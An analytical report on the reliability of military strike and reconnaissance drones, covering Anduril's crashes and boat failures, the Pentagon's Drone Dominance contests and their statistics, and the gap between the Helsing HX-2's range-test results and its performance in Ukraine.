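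The crashes that drew the most attention had happened earlier that month at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, in tests of the Altius, a winged drone that can carry cameras or explosives. A military plane released one to test whether it could take flight and conduct surveillance, but the drone nosedived 8,000 feet (2.4 km) into the ground. A second spiralled to earth in a separate test shortly afterwards. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites an Air Force test summary for both crashes but gives no cause for either.

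Anduril answered with a long blog post, which Chomsky describes in detail in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. According to the post, checks at a separate site during an Altius trial revealed a software fault that made the launch tube recoil unsafely. Engineers paused the demonstration and fixed the fault, and an Altius flew two days later. This is a good example of useful testing, but the recoil doesn't explain why a drone would fall from the sky after leaving the plane.

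Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones, which are built like miniature helicopters, to Ukraine early in the full-scale war. Russian jamming defeated them, frustrating the soldiers using them. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misjudged how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt a flight plan. The company's spokesperson replied, accurately but incompletely, that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time.

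An improved model, the Ghost X, reached the Ukrainian front in December 2023. Anduril says the model later met new performance standards there and in the US government's electronic warfare tests. In January 2025, a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an American exercise at Hohenfels in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed.

About 100 Altius drones went to Ukraine in 2023. Luckey said in March 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets", but he did not list the targets. Britain then arranged a further £30 million order, and its defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with the drones. The Ukrainian armed forces declined to comment.

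In its reply, Anduril admits that early in the war, jamming left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15%, and that the Altius and Ghost both struggled. It does not give a separate hit rate for the Altius.

Anduril's most serious software failure happened at sea. In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice when boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal excerpt in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at more than a dozen. These boats became a hazard to other vessels, and crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the problem was corrected immediately. The Navy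 said it had handled the exercise safely.

Luckey complained that the newspaper had treated a boat's correct response to a faulty command as a failure, according to TBPN Digest (2025). He has a point, because a boat should stop when it receives a faulty command. But the source of that command still needs explaining, and Anduril said in its own post that the towing was due to a software fault, which it later fixed. Stopping is also less safe for a dozen boats in the way of other traffic than for one boat in open water.

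The twelve boats stopped together because they shared software, so the event should count as one failure rather than twelve. If each boat had an independent 10% chance of stopping, all twelve would stop together about once in a trillion launches. A fleet that runs on one program can look very reliable before a fault in that program stops every boat.

### Sorting the failures by cause

The Navy had other accidents with drone boats that summer. David Jeans of Reuters reported that during a test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled and another hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic and BlackSea had built the two boats. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. The captain declined medical attention.

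A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. In April, the Navy office in charge had called a successful demonstration of software for BlackSea's boats "a major step forward".

| Failure | Known cause | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
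| Virtus near Munster, October 2025 | Not public | Unknown |
| Virtus in Kenya, October 2025 | Battery malfunction on one drone; no public cause for the other miss | Mechanical or electrical, in part |
| Ghost in Ukraine, from 2022 | Jammed satellite navigation, terrain | Navigation |
| Altius in Ukraine, early in the war | Jamming | Link or navigation |
| Ghost X at Hohenfels, January 2025 | Rotor | Mechanical |
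| Lattice boats, May 2025 | Software fault; boats rejected commands | Autonomy software |
| BlackSea and Saronic boats, summer 2025 | Software failures, poor communication between programs, human error | Autonomy software and people |
| Fury, Anduril's uncrewed fighter jet, August 2025 | Foreign object in the engine, before a planned flight | Mechanical |
| Altius at Eglin, November 2025 | Not public | Unknown |

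Few of these failures had much to do with what most people think of as artificial intelligence. Nobody has reported that a drone in this list mistook one object for another. The known causes in the air were mostly rotor problems, battery problems and jammed satellite signals, and the autonomy failures at sea look like problems getting programs to work together.

How well a repaired system's test results predict its performance in combat also depends on what caused the failure. A repaired rotor that works in Germany will probably work in Ukraine, but a navigation system that works on a range without jamming may still fail at the front, because the enemy will keep changing the interference. The causes are missing for the two Altius crashes and the two Virtus misses near Munster, the four failures from which we would learn the most about these products.

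### The case for failing often

Anduril admits in its post that "we do fail … a lot". The company says that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year, and that the newspapers picked out a tiny fraction of them. Some failures are intentional, as engineers push a machine until something breaks to find its limits. The Daily Wire quotes the company as testing "five days a week, nearly 52 weeks a year".

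The general argument is strong. A fault that destroys a drone on a test range could kill a crew if it first appeared at the front. Engineers who fear bad headlines will run easier tests and find fewer faults. Madeline Hart, who co-wrote a book with the technology chief of the software company Palantir, argues that testing to failure helped the United States build better weapons faster during the Cold War. Peter Thiel co-founded Palantir and has backed both Stark and Anduril, so this view is not disinterested. One of Resilience Media's sources adds that an established contractor might have had the same trouble as Stark, but out of sight in its own test centre.

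People with less at stake make similar points. A source in the British defence ministry told Resilience Media that it was refreshing to see real range tests instead of claims that are hard to verify. The journalist Reed Albergotti writes in *Anduril CEO* (2025) that if occasional test failures are the worst anyone can say about Anduril, the company is doing very well.

Anduril's "tiny fraction" argument is weaker than it sounds because it compares only the failures that reached the press with all the tests the company ran. A failure rate would count all failures, and by Anduril's own account there are a lot of them. The reported crashes may well be a tiny fraction of the tests because most crashes went unreported.

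Anduril also told Reuters that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments. Anduril did not give the results, and Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed. Anisimov's talk on the Uran-9, by contrast, listed failures but no operating hours. If the two Eglin crashes were the only ones in the Altius's 2,000 hours, it would crash about once in 1,000 hours, which is respectable for a small drone. With 50 crashes, the rate would be once in 40 hours. There is also no public count of misses and attempts, so neither Anduril nor the critics who call the Altius unreliable can put a number on its reliability.

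The figures for the Ghost X are somewhat better. Anduril says one Army brigade flew it for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 sorties, and that 13 Army units flew it for more than 1,200 hours in a year. A spokesman for the brigade's division praised its performance but said it needed better power management in extreme cold. Here too, nobody has said how many crashes went unfilmed. If the filmed crash was the only one, it would be no cause for concern in a record of that size.

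Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Albergotti that established contractors were "fighting dirty" to hurt the company. They may have been, and a rival would certainly choose the worst incidents to leak, so the press coverage is a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. But his claim doesn't cast doubt on the incidents themselves, which are documented in an Air Force summary, a Navy report and a video that Reuters verified.

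John Ridge of the NATO Innovation Fund, which has invested in Stark, told Resilience Media that the real test is whether a company can learn from failed trials and build a better version. The Ghost meets that standard fairly well, because jamming defeated the first model and the known crash of the second had a different cause. The Virtus may meet it too, if the December 2025 and August 2026 trials were at least as hard as the October ones.

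### Failures before and after a sale

*The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet*, in the newsletter Defense Tech Signals, makes the best objection to the makers' reply. Its author, who has a military background, accepts test failures. The author argues that a company may develop a system, let soldiers try it out with its faults, or sell it as ready for war, but may not win contracts by claiming that a system is ready and then, when it fails, say that it is still in development.

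By this standard, the damaged Fury engine hardly matters, because the jet was a prototype awaiting a test flight and nobody was relying on it. The Lattice boats are a harder case. The Navy was experimenting with them, but the experiment put sailors and other vessels at risk. Software for such an experiment needs to be checked beforehand, which is what the four sailors were asking for.

The Altius fares worst. Anduril had called it battle-ready and sent it to Ukraine, and Taiwan's army had received 131 of the company's drones in 2025, the year of the Eglin crashes. The Pentagon announced another Altius purchase, worth up to $50 million, on the same day as the Air Force demonstration. Opening its wings and flying after release is about the most basic thing an air-launched drone has to do, so the Eglin tests are hard to see as an attempt to find the limits of a mature product. Anduril might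 have been testing a new version or launch method, which would be a reasonable excuse if the company said so.

In its post, Anduril also cites the view that troops are far better off with an "85 percent solution" now than waiting for a perfect one that nobody can build in time. Many Ukrainian soldiers would probably agree, but they would want to know that a new drone was an 85 percent solution, because they have to choose between it and the one they already use. Resilience Media's Ukrainian military contacts said that people can die when new technology works less well than the existing option.

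It is also hard to say when development ends for a weapon whose software keeps changing. Anduril says its teams in Ukraine "push software updates in real time", which is probably the right way to fight an enemy who adapts. But a company that dismisses an old failure because it has since changed the drone should be equally careful about citing old successes. Stark told Militarnyi that the system it deploys in Ukraine works on a different concept from the German and British versions, with one drone to find the target and a separate munition to strike it. If so, we can infer little about how Stark's drones perform in Ukraine from the misses near Munster and in Kenya, or about the drones Germany is buying from Stark's service in Ukraine.

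## The Pentagon's drone contests, flown by soldiers

Stark and Anduril could dispute what their crashes meant partly because nobody had given every company the same test and published the results. In 2026 the Pentagon began doing roughly that for small attack drones. In its Drone Dominance Program, soldiers fly all the companies' drones through the same missions at a test range. The Pentagon then posts a ranking online and places the largest orders with the companies at the top.

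The Pentagon calls these contests Gauntlets. They are much better evidence than a manufacturer's demonstration, but they don't measure field reliability. The improvement officials reported between the first two is also hard to interpret.

### The rules

The program has $1.1 billion to spend over four contests. West and Metz (2026), in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, told the Senate that the program intends to buy over 200,000 drones by January 2028. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) said in a notice to industry that it would stop buying from "paper requirements" and buy "demonstrated capabilities through live competition". It pays a fixed price, and only for drones it accepts on delivery.

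The first Gauntlet differed from a demonstration in that the company did not choose the task, the pilots or the results to publish. The pilots came mainly from the Army, the Marine Corps and special operations units, and they had only two hours of training on each drone, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. Owen West, then the Pentagon's senior adviser for the program, called military operators "the designers and the judges" at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026).

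The short training exposed weaknesses that an expert company pilot would have hidden. Travis Metz, the program's head, said in a talk that some companies had hardware that could in theory do the missions but faltered because their controls, manuals or lessons couldn't make an average soldier competent in two hours (Zoldi, *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*).

Companies knew in advance roughly what the tests would involve, and all had the same chance to prepare. An early notice that DefenseScoop quoted described a 10 km strike over open ground and a 1 km strike in a mock town, both with a dummy payload of at least 2 kg.

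### The first contest

The Pentagon invited 25 companies to a contest held at Fort Benning, Georgia, from 18 February to 1 March 2026. About 60 operators flew roughly 800 sorties. Press lists of the participants add up to 26 companies. The extra one may be Nokturnal AI, which disappeared from the official list in February but was later among the winners.

In the long-range task, soldiers had to fly a drone to a net 10 km away, with intermediate points at 2.5, 5 and 7.5 km. In the urban task, they searched a built-up area for a target, which in some runs was one room deep inside a building. Companies could also earn bonus points in an optional live-fire test, flown by their own pilots rather than by soldiers.

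Evaluators recorded strike accuracy, setup time and time to find the target. The operators then answered questions about each drone, including "Would you take this drone to battle?" Metz said the answers to that question correlated with every other measure. The correlation is encouraging, but an operator who has just watched a drone hit its target is likely to say yes, so the answers may add little information beyond the strike results.

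Each company's final score, from 0 to 100, was based on its performance in the two missions, the operators' opinions and an estimate of how many drones it could build. Eleven companies won orders, ranging from up to 2,500 drones for first place to 1,500 for eleventh. Skycutter, a London company working with the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall, won with 99.3 points. The American start-up Neros came second with 87.5. The bottom six winners scored between 70 and 73, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*.

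The ranking does not measure accuracy, and a score of 70 does not mean that a drone hit 70% of its targets. Five of the nine companies that the program ranked for the urban strike won no order, while Ascent AeroSystems came tenth overall and had the best rating for readiness to produce. Both results make sense for a buyer who needs thousands of drones within months.

Luck may also have had a large effect on the lower places. Each team used up only ten drones, and Metz acknowledged that the weather and differences between operators had added noise. Skycutter's lead of almost 12 points may well be real, but we can learn very little from the 2.9 points between sixth and eleventh place, even though they were worth 500 drones. Officials wrote that the ranking was "not a statement about the best drones in the industry", according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s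 Drone Dominance Program*.

### Jamming and darkness

The first contest almost certainly included no deliberate jamming. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* says the long-range task was set in a "non-jamming environment", and Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the contest explicitly left out resistance to counter-drone systems. In their official testimony, West and Metz don't address jamming in the first contest explicitly, saying only that counter-drone measures "will increase" in each later phase.

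The radios did face one obstacle, which nobody had planned, when Georgia's pine trees weakened their signals. Some of the best performers were drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable. Skycutter's winning Shrike used about 20 km of this cable, so its near-perfect score is little evidence of how the radio-controlled majority would perform against an enemy's jammers.

Sources disagree on whether the first contest included night flying. Zoldi lists urban missions by day and night, while Inside Unmanned Systems says the contest did not test night operations. Defense Daily mentions an optional night strike that did not count toward the ranking, which would explain most of the disagreement. The Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* describes night operations as an expansion for the second contest.

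### The second contest

For the second contest, the program held a qualifier in June at Camp Grayling, Michigan, where 49 companies flew 79 systems with their own pilots. The rules appear in *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) from S2MARTS, a Pentagon contracting channel. Companies could enter a long-range drone, a close-quarters drone for buildings, trenches and tunnels, or both. About ten in each category would advance.

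Each of those companies then had to deliver 120 drones at least two weeks before the final or forfeit its place and its payment. Soldiers would train for about three days on drones from that batch and fly the rest in the contest, so a company would find it hard to win with a few carefully built prototypes. The companies would not know the full scenarios in advance and could not expect to talk to the soldiers during them.

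The final took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 platforms from 19 companies, according to officials quoted by Harper (2026) in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Eleven competed in long-range strike and twelve in close quarters. Neros says it used the same platform for both, so the 23 seem to be entries rather than separate designs.

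Perennial Autonomy, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, won the long-range category. Neros won the close-quarters category and came third at long range. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports orders for 8,000 drones from Perennial and 14,000 from Neros. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 in all.

This time the drones faced an opponent. The request called for missions under jamming of both control links and satellite navigation, and the Ukrainian company Phantom Defense built the counter-drone environment, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian producer that neutralized more than 7,000 drones over 100 square kilometers*. Jammers from a company with recent experience against Russian drones probably simulate the front far better than an empty range does.

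The second contest was less open about scoring than the first. DroneXL (2026) reported that the program had published its scoring method for the first contest, but S2MARTS announced that it would not share the calculations for the second. This may stop companies from designing for the score, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing how much of a ranking came from hitting targets. Companies could also request a "demo lane" to show abilities that the standard tests missed, and the judges could take the result into account.

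After its drone placed first among eleven, Perennial announced that its systems had "proved their operational reliability under heavily contested conditions". The ranking shows that the drone did better than its competitors. To show that it was reliable, Perennial would need to report how many of its flights failed.

### The 24% comparison

Officials said that all 11 platforms they evaluated at long distance reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of drones reached 10 km in the first contest. On a quick reading, this suggests that success rose from 24% to 100% in six months, despite the longer distance.

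It isn't clear what the 24% is a share of. If "drones" means individual aircraft or flights, the announcement compares a success rate per flight with a count of platforms that succeeded at least once. A platform that gets many attempts can easily pass the second standard with a poor success rate. Suppose that each of the 11 platforms flew toward the 15 km mark 20 times, and that each flight had the same 24% chance of arriving. The chance that a given platform arrives at least once is $1 - 0.76^{20}$, or 99.6%, and the chance that all 11 do is about 96%. The headline would then be true although the drones had not become any more likely to complete a flight. (The 20 flights are invented, but the second contest averaged about 81 sorties per entry across all its tasks.)

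Alternatively, "drones" may mean models. This is plausible because six of 25 is exactly 24%, and the program ranked seven companies for long-distance strike in the first contest. The two figures would then use the same unit but still describe very different groups of drones.

| | First contest | Second contest |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 25 companies chosen on paper | Flying qualifier for 79 systems |
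| Design | One drone for both missions | Could specialise in long range |
| Pilots' training | About two hours | About three days |
| Ground | Pine forest in Georgia | Fort Carson, Colorado |
| Jamming | Apparently none | Control links and satellite navigation |

The selection of entrants matters most. The qualifier was supposed to eliminate any long-range drone that could not fly 10 km. The same rule before the first contest would have excluded most of the models that failed to reach 10 km, raising the 24% close to 100% without any change in the technology. Six of the 11 long-range entrants had also already won orders in the first contest.

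Specialised designs and longer training would also have raised the success rate, while the jamming and the thin air at Fort Carson, at about 1,800 metres, would have lowered it. Two numbers are not enough to separate these effects.

The drones probably improved somewhat between the contests. Eleven entries reached 15 km despite jamming, and if the 24% refers to models, only about six had reached 10 km in the earlier contest without jamming. A fair comparison would include only companies that flew in both contests and measure the share of their long-range flights that reached 10 km in each. The program presumably has the data for this.

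### Deliveries and the Mojave exercise

A contest score is based on a few dozen drones, but an army needs thousands that arrive on time and still work after weeks in a vehicle. The winners of the first contest had about five months to deliver their drones. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that by 25 August 2026, after that period had ended, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones listed on the program's order-tracking site. That is 60% of the listed drones and 45% of the 30,000 that officials said they had ordered.

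Only three of the 11 companies had finished. Neros delivered all 2,400 of its drones in early July and received a bonus order for 2,000 more. Skycutter, the winner, had delivered some, but the tracker listed them all as "pending inspection", which could reflect either faulty parts or slow paperwork. Perennial had taken over the third-place order from another company linked to Schmidt. The tracker showed no deliveries from Perennial, which won the long-range category a month later.

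Roblin blames the delays on a shortage of motors, batteries, sensors and chips made outside China, which are needed because US law bars many Chinese parts. The program's designers expected the shortage and hoped that large orders would push suppliers to expand. The delays therefore aren't evidence that the drones fly badly, but they do mean that fewer drones are available in the field.

In July 2026, more than 8,500 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division spent ten days fighting a mock enemy at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, in an exercise called Project Convergence Capstone 6. Their drones included the Neros Archer, one of the contest's successful designs, as well as Teledyne FLIR's Rogue 1 and Anduril's Bolt-M. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* is based on four days at the exercise and interviews with the soldiers who flew the drones.

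Heat was a serious problem. A soldier flying the Bolt-M said it would overheat if it stayed in the air too long, and Anduril had supplied a "cheat sheet" for when this happened. Soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in ice water over hot equipment. Anduril acknowledged the overheating and said it was working on the hardware and the procedures.

Desert ridges blocked the radio signal, much as buildings had blocked the Uran-9's. When an Archer flew out of its antenna's range, the scouts sometimes had to carry the antenna up a hill to regain contact, which could have revealed their position. The mock enemy's jammers also disrupted the video until the pilots flew the drones above the jammers' range.

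On the first day, scouts tried to carry the Archer's case and 11 batteries to an observation post and arrived exhausted from the weight. They settled on two batteries. A team with two batteries can fly far less often than a team with 11, so a test that supplies a full set beside the launch point overstates what the drone can do for soldiers on foot.

Several soldiers said they flew much shorter distances than the makers advertise, but this is limited evidence of the drones' maximum range because they shared the airspace with other aircraft and had chosen to make more flights at shorter range. In the mock battle, one platoon leader with only one armoured vehicle left used a drone to knock out passing enemy vehicles without exposing the platoon. The Archer team had not had a crash at Fort Irwin since it started using the range-extending antenna.

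The 4th Infantry Division kept company staff out of the training area so that soldiers would have to work without them. Teledyne's spokesperson objected that this made it hard to tell a faulty drone from an operator's mistake, and that the company had been given very little time to train the operators. Both complaints are reasonable if the aim is to repair the drone, but for a commander deciding whether to rely on it, repeated mistakes by poorly trained soldiers also count as failures.

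These are interviews, so they don't measure how often anything failed, and the Archer is the only link between the exercise and the contests. But within days soldiers found problems with heat, ridges and carrying weight, which can easily go unnoticed in a short contest at one site.

### Who tests independently

Soldiers, rather than the makers, fly the drones in the Gauntlets, but the contests aren't independent of the buyer. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, runs the program with the office responsible for the Pentagon's test ranges. DIU must spend the money and reach the target of 200,000 drones, and it also announces the results. Even honest staff may prefer to publish a flattering comparison rather than a count of failures.

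Independent testing is done by each armed service's own test command and, above them, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. At the Fort Irwin exercise, evaluators from the Army's test command compared soldiers' complaints with digital logs to find the cause. But the command concentrated on a new command network, while another Army office gathered the feedback on drones. Senior Army leaders declared the exercise a success on the day it ended, while the test command was still working on its results.

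The 2025 cuts left the Director's office with much less capacity to fill such gaps. Its workload rose from about three programs per civilian post to nearly six at the low point, then fell to about four after the office regained some posts. It would still be almost six if the oversight list had not shrunk by a third.

A program that leaves the list may still get thorough testing, but its own service then has much more say over how hard the tests are and what the public learns. Steckler argues that the Pentagon should modernise its testing, and that "gutting" it could endanger soldiers and discourage them from adopting AI, which they will use widely only if they trust it.

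The cuts probably didn't remove an existing check on the Gauntlets, because the Pentagon buys the winning drones as "prototypes", even in batches of 8,000, and bases the orders on the leaderboard. It may then award a production contract without another competition. But the cuts make it less likely that anyone outside the program will have time to ask for the missing failure counts.

### Why jamming ranges are scarce

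Testers also need a place where they can jam signals. A jammer strong enough to disable a drone can disrupt satellite navigation or communications for people outside the test. In the United States, a test that interferes with those signals needs approval under the rules of the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*). Most small companies have no access to a range where such tests are possible.

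In June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit took five companies to a remote part of Alaska to fly their drones against simulated enemy jammers for four days. Most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. At first the drones had trouble holding targets and following routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was less mature than expected. Several companies had improved their systems by the end.

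Engineers made visible progress in four days, which suggests they can fix some of these faults quickly once they see them. But a company that can't test against jamming may first discover them in front of its customer, or in a war. For the third contest, DIU and its partners plan a "semi-persistent" test environment that may include satellite-navigation jamming, where companies could adapt their drones within weeks. If they open it to companies that haven't yet won an order, it could improve reliability more than another leaderboard would.

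## The Helsing HX-2 in trials and in combat

Figures for Helsing's HX-2 come from test ranges in several countries and from the front in Ukraine, so one drone can be compared across settings, whereas the Pentagon's contests compared many drones on the same tests. The figures range from 36% to 100%, but other conditions always differed along with the location.

| Setting | Result | Who flew | Who gave the figure | Version | Jamming |
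|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munster, Germany, October 2025 | 17 hits in 17 launches | Not public | Leak from a secret army trial | Not public | None reported |
| Kenya, October–November 2025 | 15 of 15 missions | British infantry, except for one flight | A company that took part | Not public | None reported |
| Ukraine, 2025 | 5 of 14 deployments | Ukrainian soldiers | Ukrainian document for the German ministry | Probably without all its AI functions | Russian |
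| Lithuania, spring 2026 | 15 hits in 17 sorties | US soldiers, with Helsing engineers on site | Apparently the US Army | Onboard computer vision working | Some, amount not public |
| Ukraine, undated | About 80% of launched drones | 59th Brigade | The soldiers, on video | Terminal guidance reportedly working | Russian |
| Portugal, September–October 2026 | "100%", number of strikes not given | Not public | Helsing | Not public | Satellite navigation |

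### What Helsing advertised

The HX-2 weighs 12 kg and has X-shaped wings, four electric motors and an advertised range of up to 100 km. When Helsing (2024) unveiled it, it promised that the onboard AI would provide "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance".

Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* lists the three AI functions that Helsing presented in July 2025: navigation without satellites, using a downward-facing camera and a stored map; terminal guidance; and target recognition, which finds and classifies vehicles.

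When all three work, the operator has little flying to do. Helsing's co-founder Niklas Köhler described the process at a press briefing reported in UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*. The drone receives a target's coordinates and a description, such as "main battle tank", flies to the area and looks for a match. Once the operator confirms that it has found the right target, the drone attacks.

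### The trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya

According to leaked results that Kohanets and Frolova reported, the HX-2 scored 17 hits in 17 launches at Munster. The leaked results don't specify the distance, the targets or the crew.

During the Haraka Storm exercise in Kenya, the HX-2 flew 15 strike missions over 18 days. Soldiers from the Scottish infantry battalion 2 SCOTS flew all but one of them, according to Defence Blog's *British Army trials new recon-strike drones in Kenya*. Molinelli (2025), in *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya*, says that Helsing staff carried out only the first launch. The company's engineers joked that even the battalion's bandsmen could use the drone.

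Defence Blog's account comes from a Helsing employee and gives no number of hits. ARX Robotics, a German maker of ground robots that was also at the exercise, reports that the HX-2 and ARX's Gereon robot together succeeded in 15 of 15 missions. The figure appears in ARX's *Unbemannte Systeme im Aufklärungs- & Wirkverbund* (2025) ("Uncrewed systems in the reconnaissance and strike network"), a paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register. The Gereon waited beyond the front line, up to 12 km from its operator, and watched for the mock enemy's vehicles. It then sent the HX-2 the target's current position and fresh images.

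ARX was trying to persuade Germany to buy ground robots, so it had a reason to stress both the perfect score and the robot's part in it. If the robot helped as much as ARX says, the score reflects the performance of the drone and robot together. Such help is realistic, since the Ukrainian crew that DW visited normally flies toward targets that reconnaissance pilots have found. But a robot that can sit near the target for two days and send pictures without interference is probably better help than most crews get at the front.

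Helsing also claims a hit rate close to 100% in Britain, but nobody has published the number of shots or hits. Calibre Defence reports that the company showed a video of British soldiers using the drone on Salisbury Plain.

These are still good results. The exact 95% confidence interval for the hit rate has a lower bound of 80% for 17 hits in 17 attempts and 78% for 15 in 15. The shots can't have been trivially easy, because Stark's Virtus missed on both of its attempts at each event. In Kenya, ordinary infantrymen did nearly all the flying, so the usual complaint about hand-picked pilots doesn't apply there.

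Neither trial seems to have included an opponent who jammed the drone or hid from it. Köhler said, for example, that the HX-2 would miss if a vehicle's crew set off smoke during the drone's final approach and drove away.

### The front-line tests of 2025

The bad figures from Ukraine come from two leaked documents, which press reports often run together.

Bloomberg obtained an internal German defence ministry presentation dated 20 November 2025. According to Kyiv Post's account of Bloomberg's story, the presentation reported that only 25% of the HX-2s managed to launch in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a drone unit. Militarnyi reports that three people told Bloomberg the catapult had mechanical problems. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* adds that jamming near the front cut communications between drones and operators.

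Welt reported on a Ukrainian document that recorded 5 hits in 14 HX-2 flights. POLITICO published the same figure, based on German ministry information, in an article that ECCI reprinted as *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that the flights took place in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. It isn't public which unit flew them or who judged the hits.

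POLITICO and Militarnyi say that the drone itself caused most of the failures. Its video was unstable, it had trouble acquiring targets, and its touch controls were so rigid that operators had to make risky manoeuvres. Defence24 adds that the camera was fixed and had no zoom, so operators had to fly the drone dangerously close to a target to identify it, and lost drones before they could strike.

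Technical failures are hard to separate from enemy action this neatly. Defence24 itself opens by blaming Russian jamming for the low hit rate. A jammed link looks much like a faulty one on a pilot's screen. And if a drone flies too close because it has no zoom and a Russian soldier shoots it down, the loss could fairly be counted as either a technical failure or enemy action.

The two figures can't describe the same attempts. If the 14 deployments had included failed launches, and only a quarter of the drones had taken off, three or four would have flown, too few to hit five targets. Either the 14 deployments include only drones that took off, or the documents cover different tests.

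If both rates did apply to the same drones in sequence, only about 9% (0.25 × 0.36) would have hit anything. That figure is probably too low, because a drone that fails to launch is not necessarily lost. DW's reporter watched an HX-2 stay on its catapult when the motor failed to start, after trouble connecting to the ground station. The crew tried again and it took off. This is a success rate of 50% per launch attempt but 100% per drone, and nobody has said whether the launch rate in the German presentation was per attempt or per drone.

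Helsing denies that the HX-2 often failed at launch. It also told POLITICO that only a "low double-digit" number had flown at the front, too few for reliable conclusions about performance. Fourteen flights are too few to tell whether the true hit rate was 25% or 55%, but they are enough to show that the test-range results did not carry over to these drones in these conditions. If a drone hits 90% of the time, the chance of five or fewer hits in 14 independent attempts is about 1 in 800,000.

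European Pravda's *Media* (2026) reports that in the same month the company called the documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging". If there were too few flights to show that the drone was bad, this positive assessment has the same problem.

### AI functions missing from the delivered drones

According to the German presentation, Helsing's drones for Ukraine were supposed to have terminal guidance, mid-course navigation, and visual target acquisition. The drones in Ukraine lacked at least some of these features, so the soldiers did not test the drone that Helsing had advertised. Kyiv Post's wording suggests that all three were missing, while UAS Vision and RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's military rejects German Helsing drones over critical flaw* say only some were. Kyiv Post may have paraphrased "did not have all the components" as "lacked all the components".

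The missing software could explain several of the other complaints. With terminal guidance, a drone can continue toward its target when the video breaks up near the ground. Target recognition does some of the searching that operators were doing through a camera without a zoom. Without these functions, the HX-2 is a fast, remotely piloted drone with awkward controls that needs a good link until it reaches the target. Targeting software would not fix the problems with the catapult.

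The 5-in-14 result is therefore weak evidence about a complete HX-2, but much better evidence about what Ukraine had received by then, which is what mattered to the crews. Anyone who had planned an attack from the brochure would have been badly misled.

The dates also make it harder for Helsing to argue that the Ukrainian data reflected an earlier configuration. The first HX-2s reached Ukraine for qualification around July 2025, and the German presentation dates from November. The HX-2 achieved its perfect scores at Munster and in Kenya in October and November. If the range drones had the full software and the front-line drones did not, Helsing was flying two quite different products under one name, at most a few months apart, and quoting the results of one to defend the other. Nobody has published which software flew at Munster or in Kenya, so this difference is only suspected.

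Versions also change quickly because Helsing makes frequent test flights. Köhler said that the company had destroyed an average of 30 drones a week for about two years, which comes to roughly 3,000, and had used the flights to build simulations for training the software. A hit rate, good or bad, may therefore describe software that is no longer in use, and a buyer may not know which version a figure belongs to. POLITICO could not establish whether Germany was ordering the variant that had flown in Ukraine, and Helsing declined to discuss the differences between customers' drones, citing confidentiality.

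### Project Flytrap in Lithuania

In spring 2026 the US Army tried the HX-2 at Project Flytrap 5.0, an exercise at the Pabradė training area. *Counter-drone crucible* (Elliott, 2026) reports that the exercise ran from 27 April to 31 May and included mock battles between American cavalry soldiers and British paratroopers. Flytrap focuses mainly on defence against drones. Army Recognition reports that it assessed more than 20 systems and collected data in a standard form, so it was much more rigorous than a firing display at a trade show.

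The HX-2 flew 17 of the exercise's roughly 200 sorties, scoring 15 hits and two near misses. The figures first appeared on the news site Axios. Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Tests German HX-2 Drones Already Used by Ukraine* attributes them to the US military, and Grosswald attributes them to the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller. But Miller's published remarks contain no numbers, and *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that a Helsing representative confirmed the story. The Army probably made the count, which would make it more credible than a count by the company, but the sourcing is weak.

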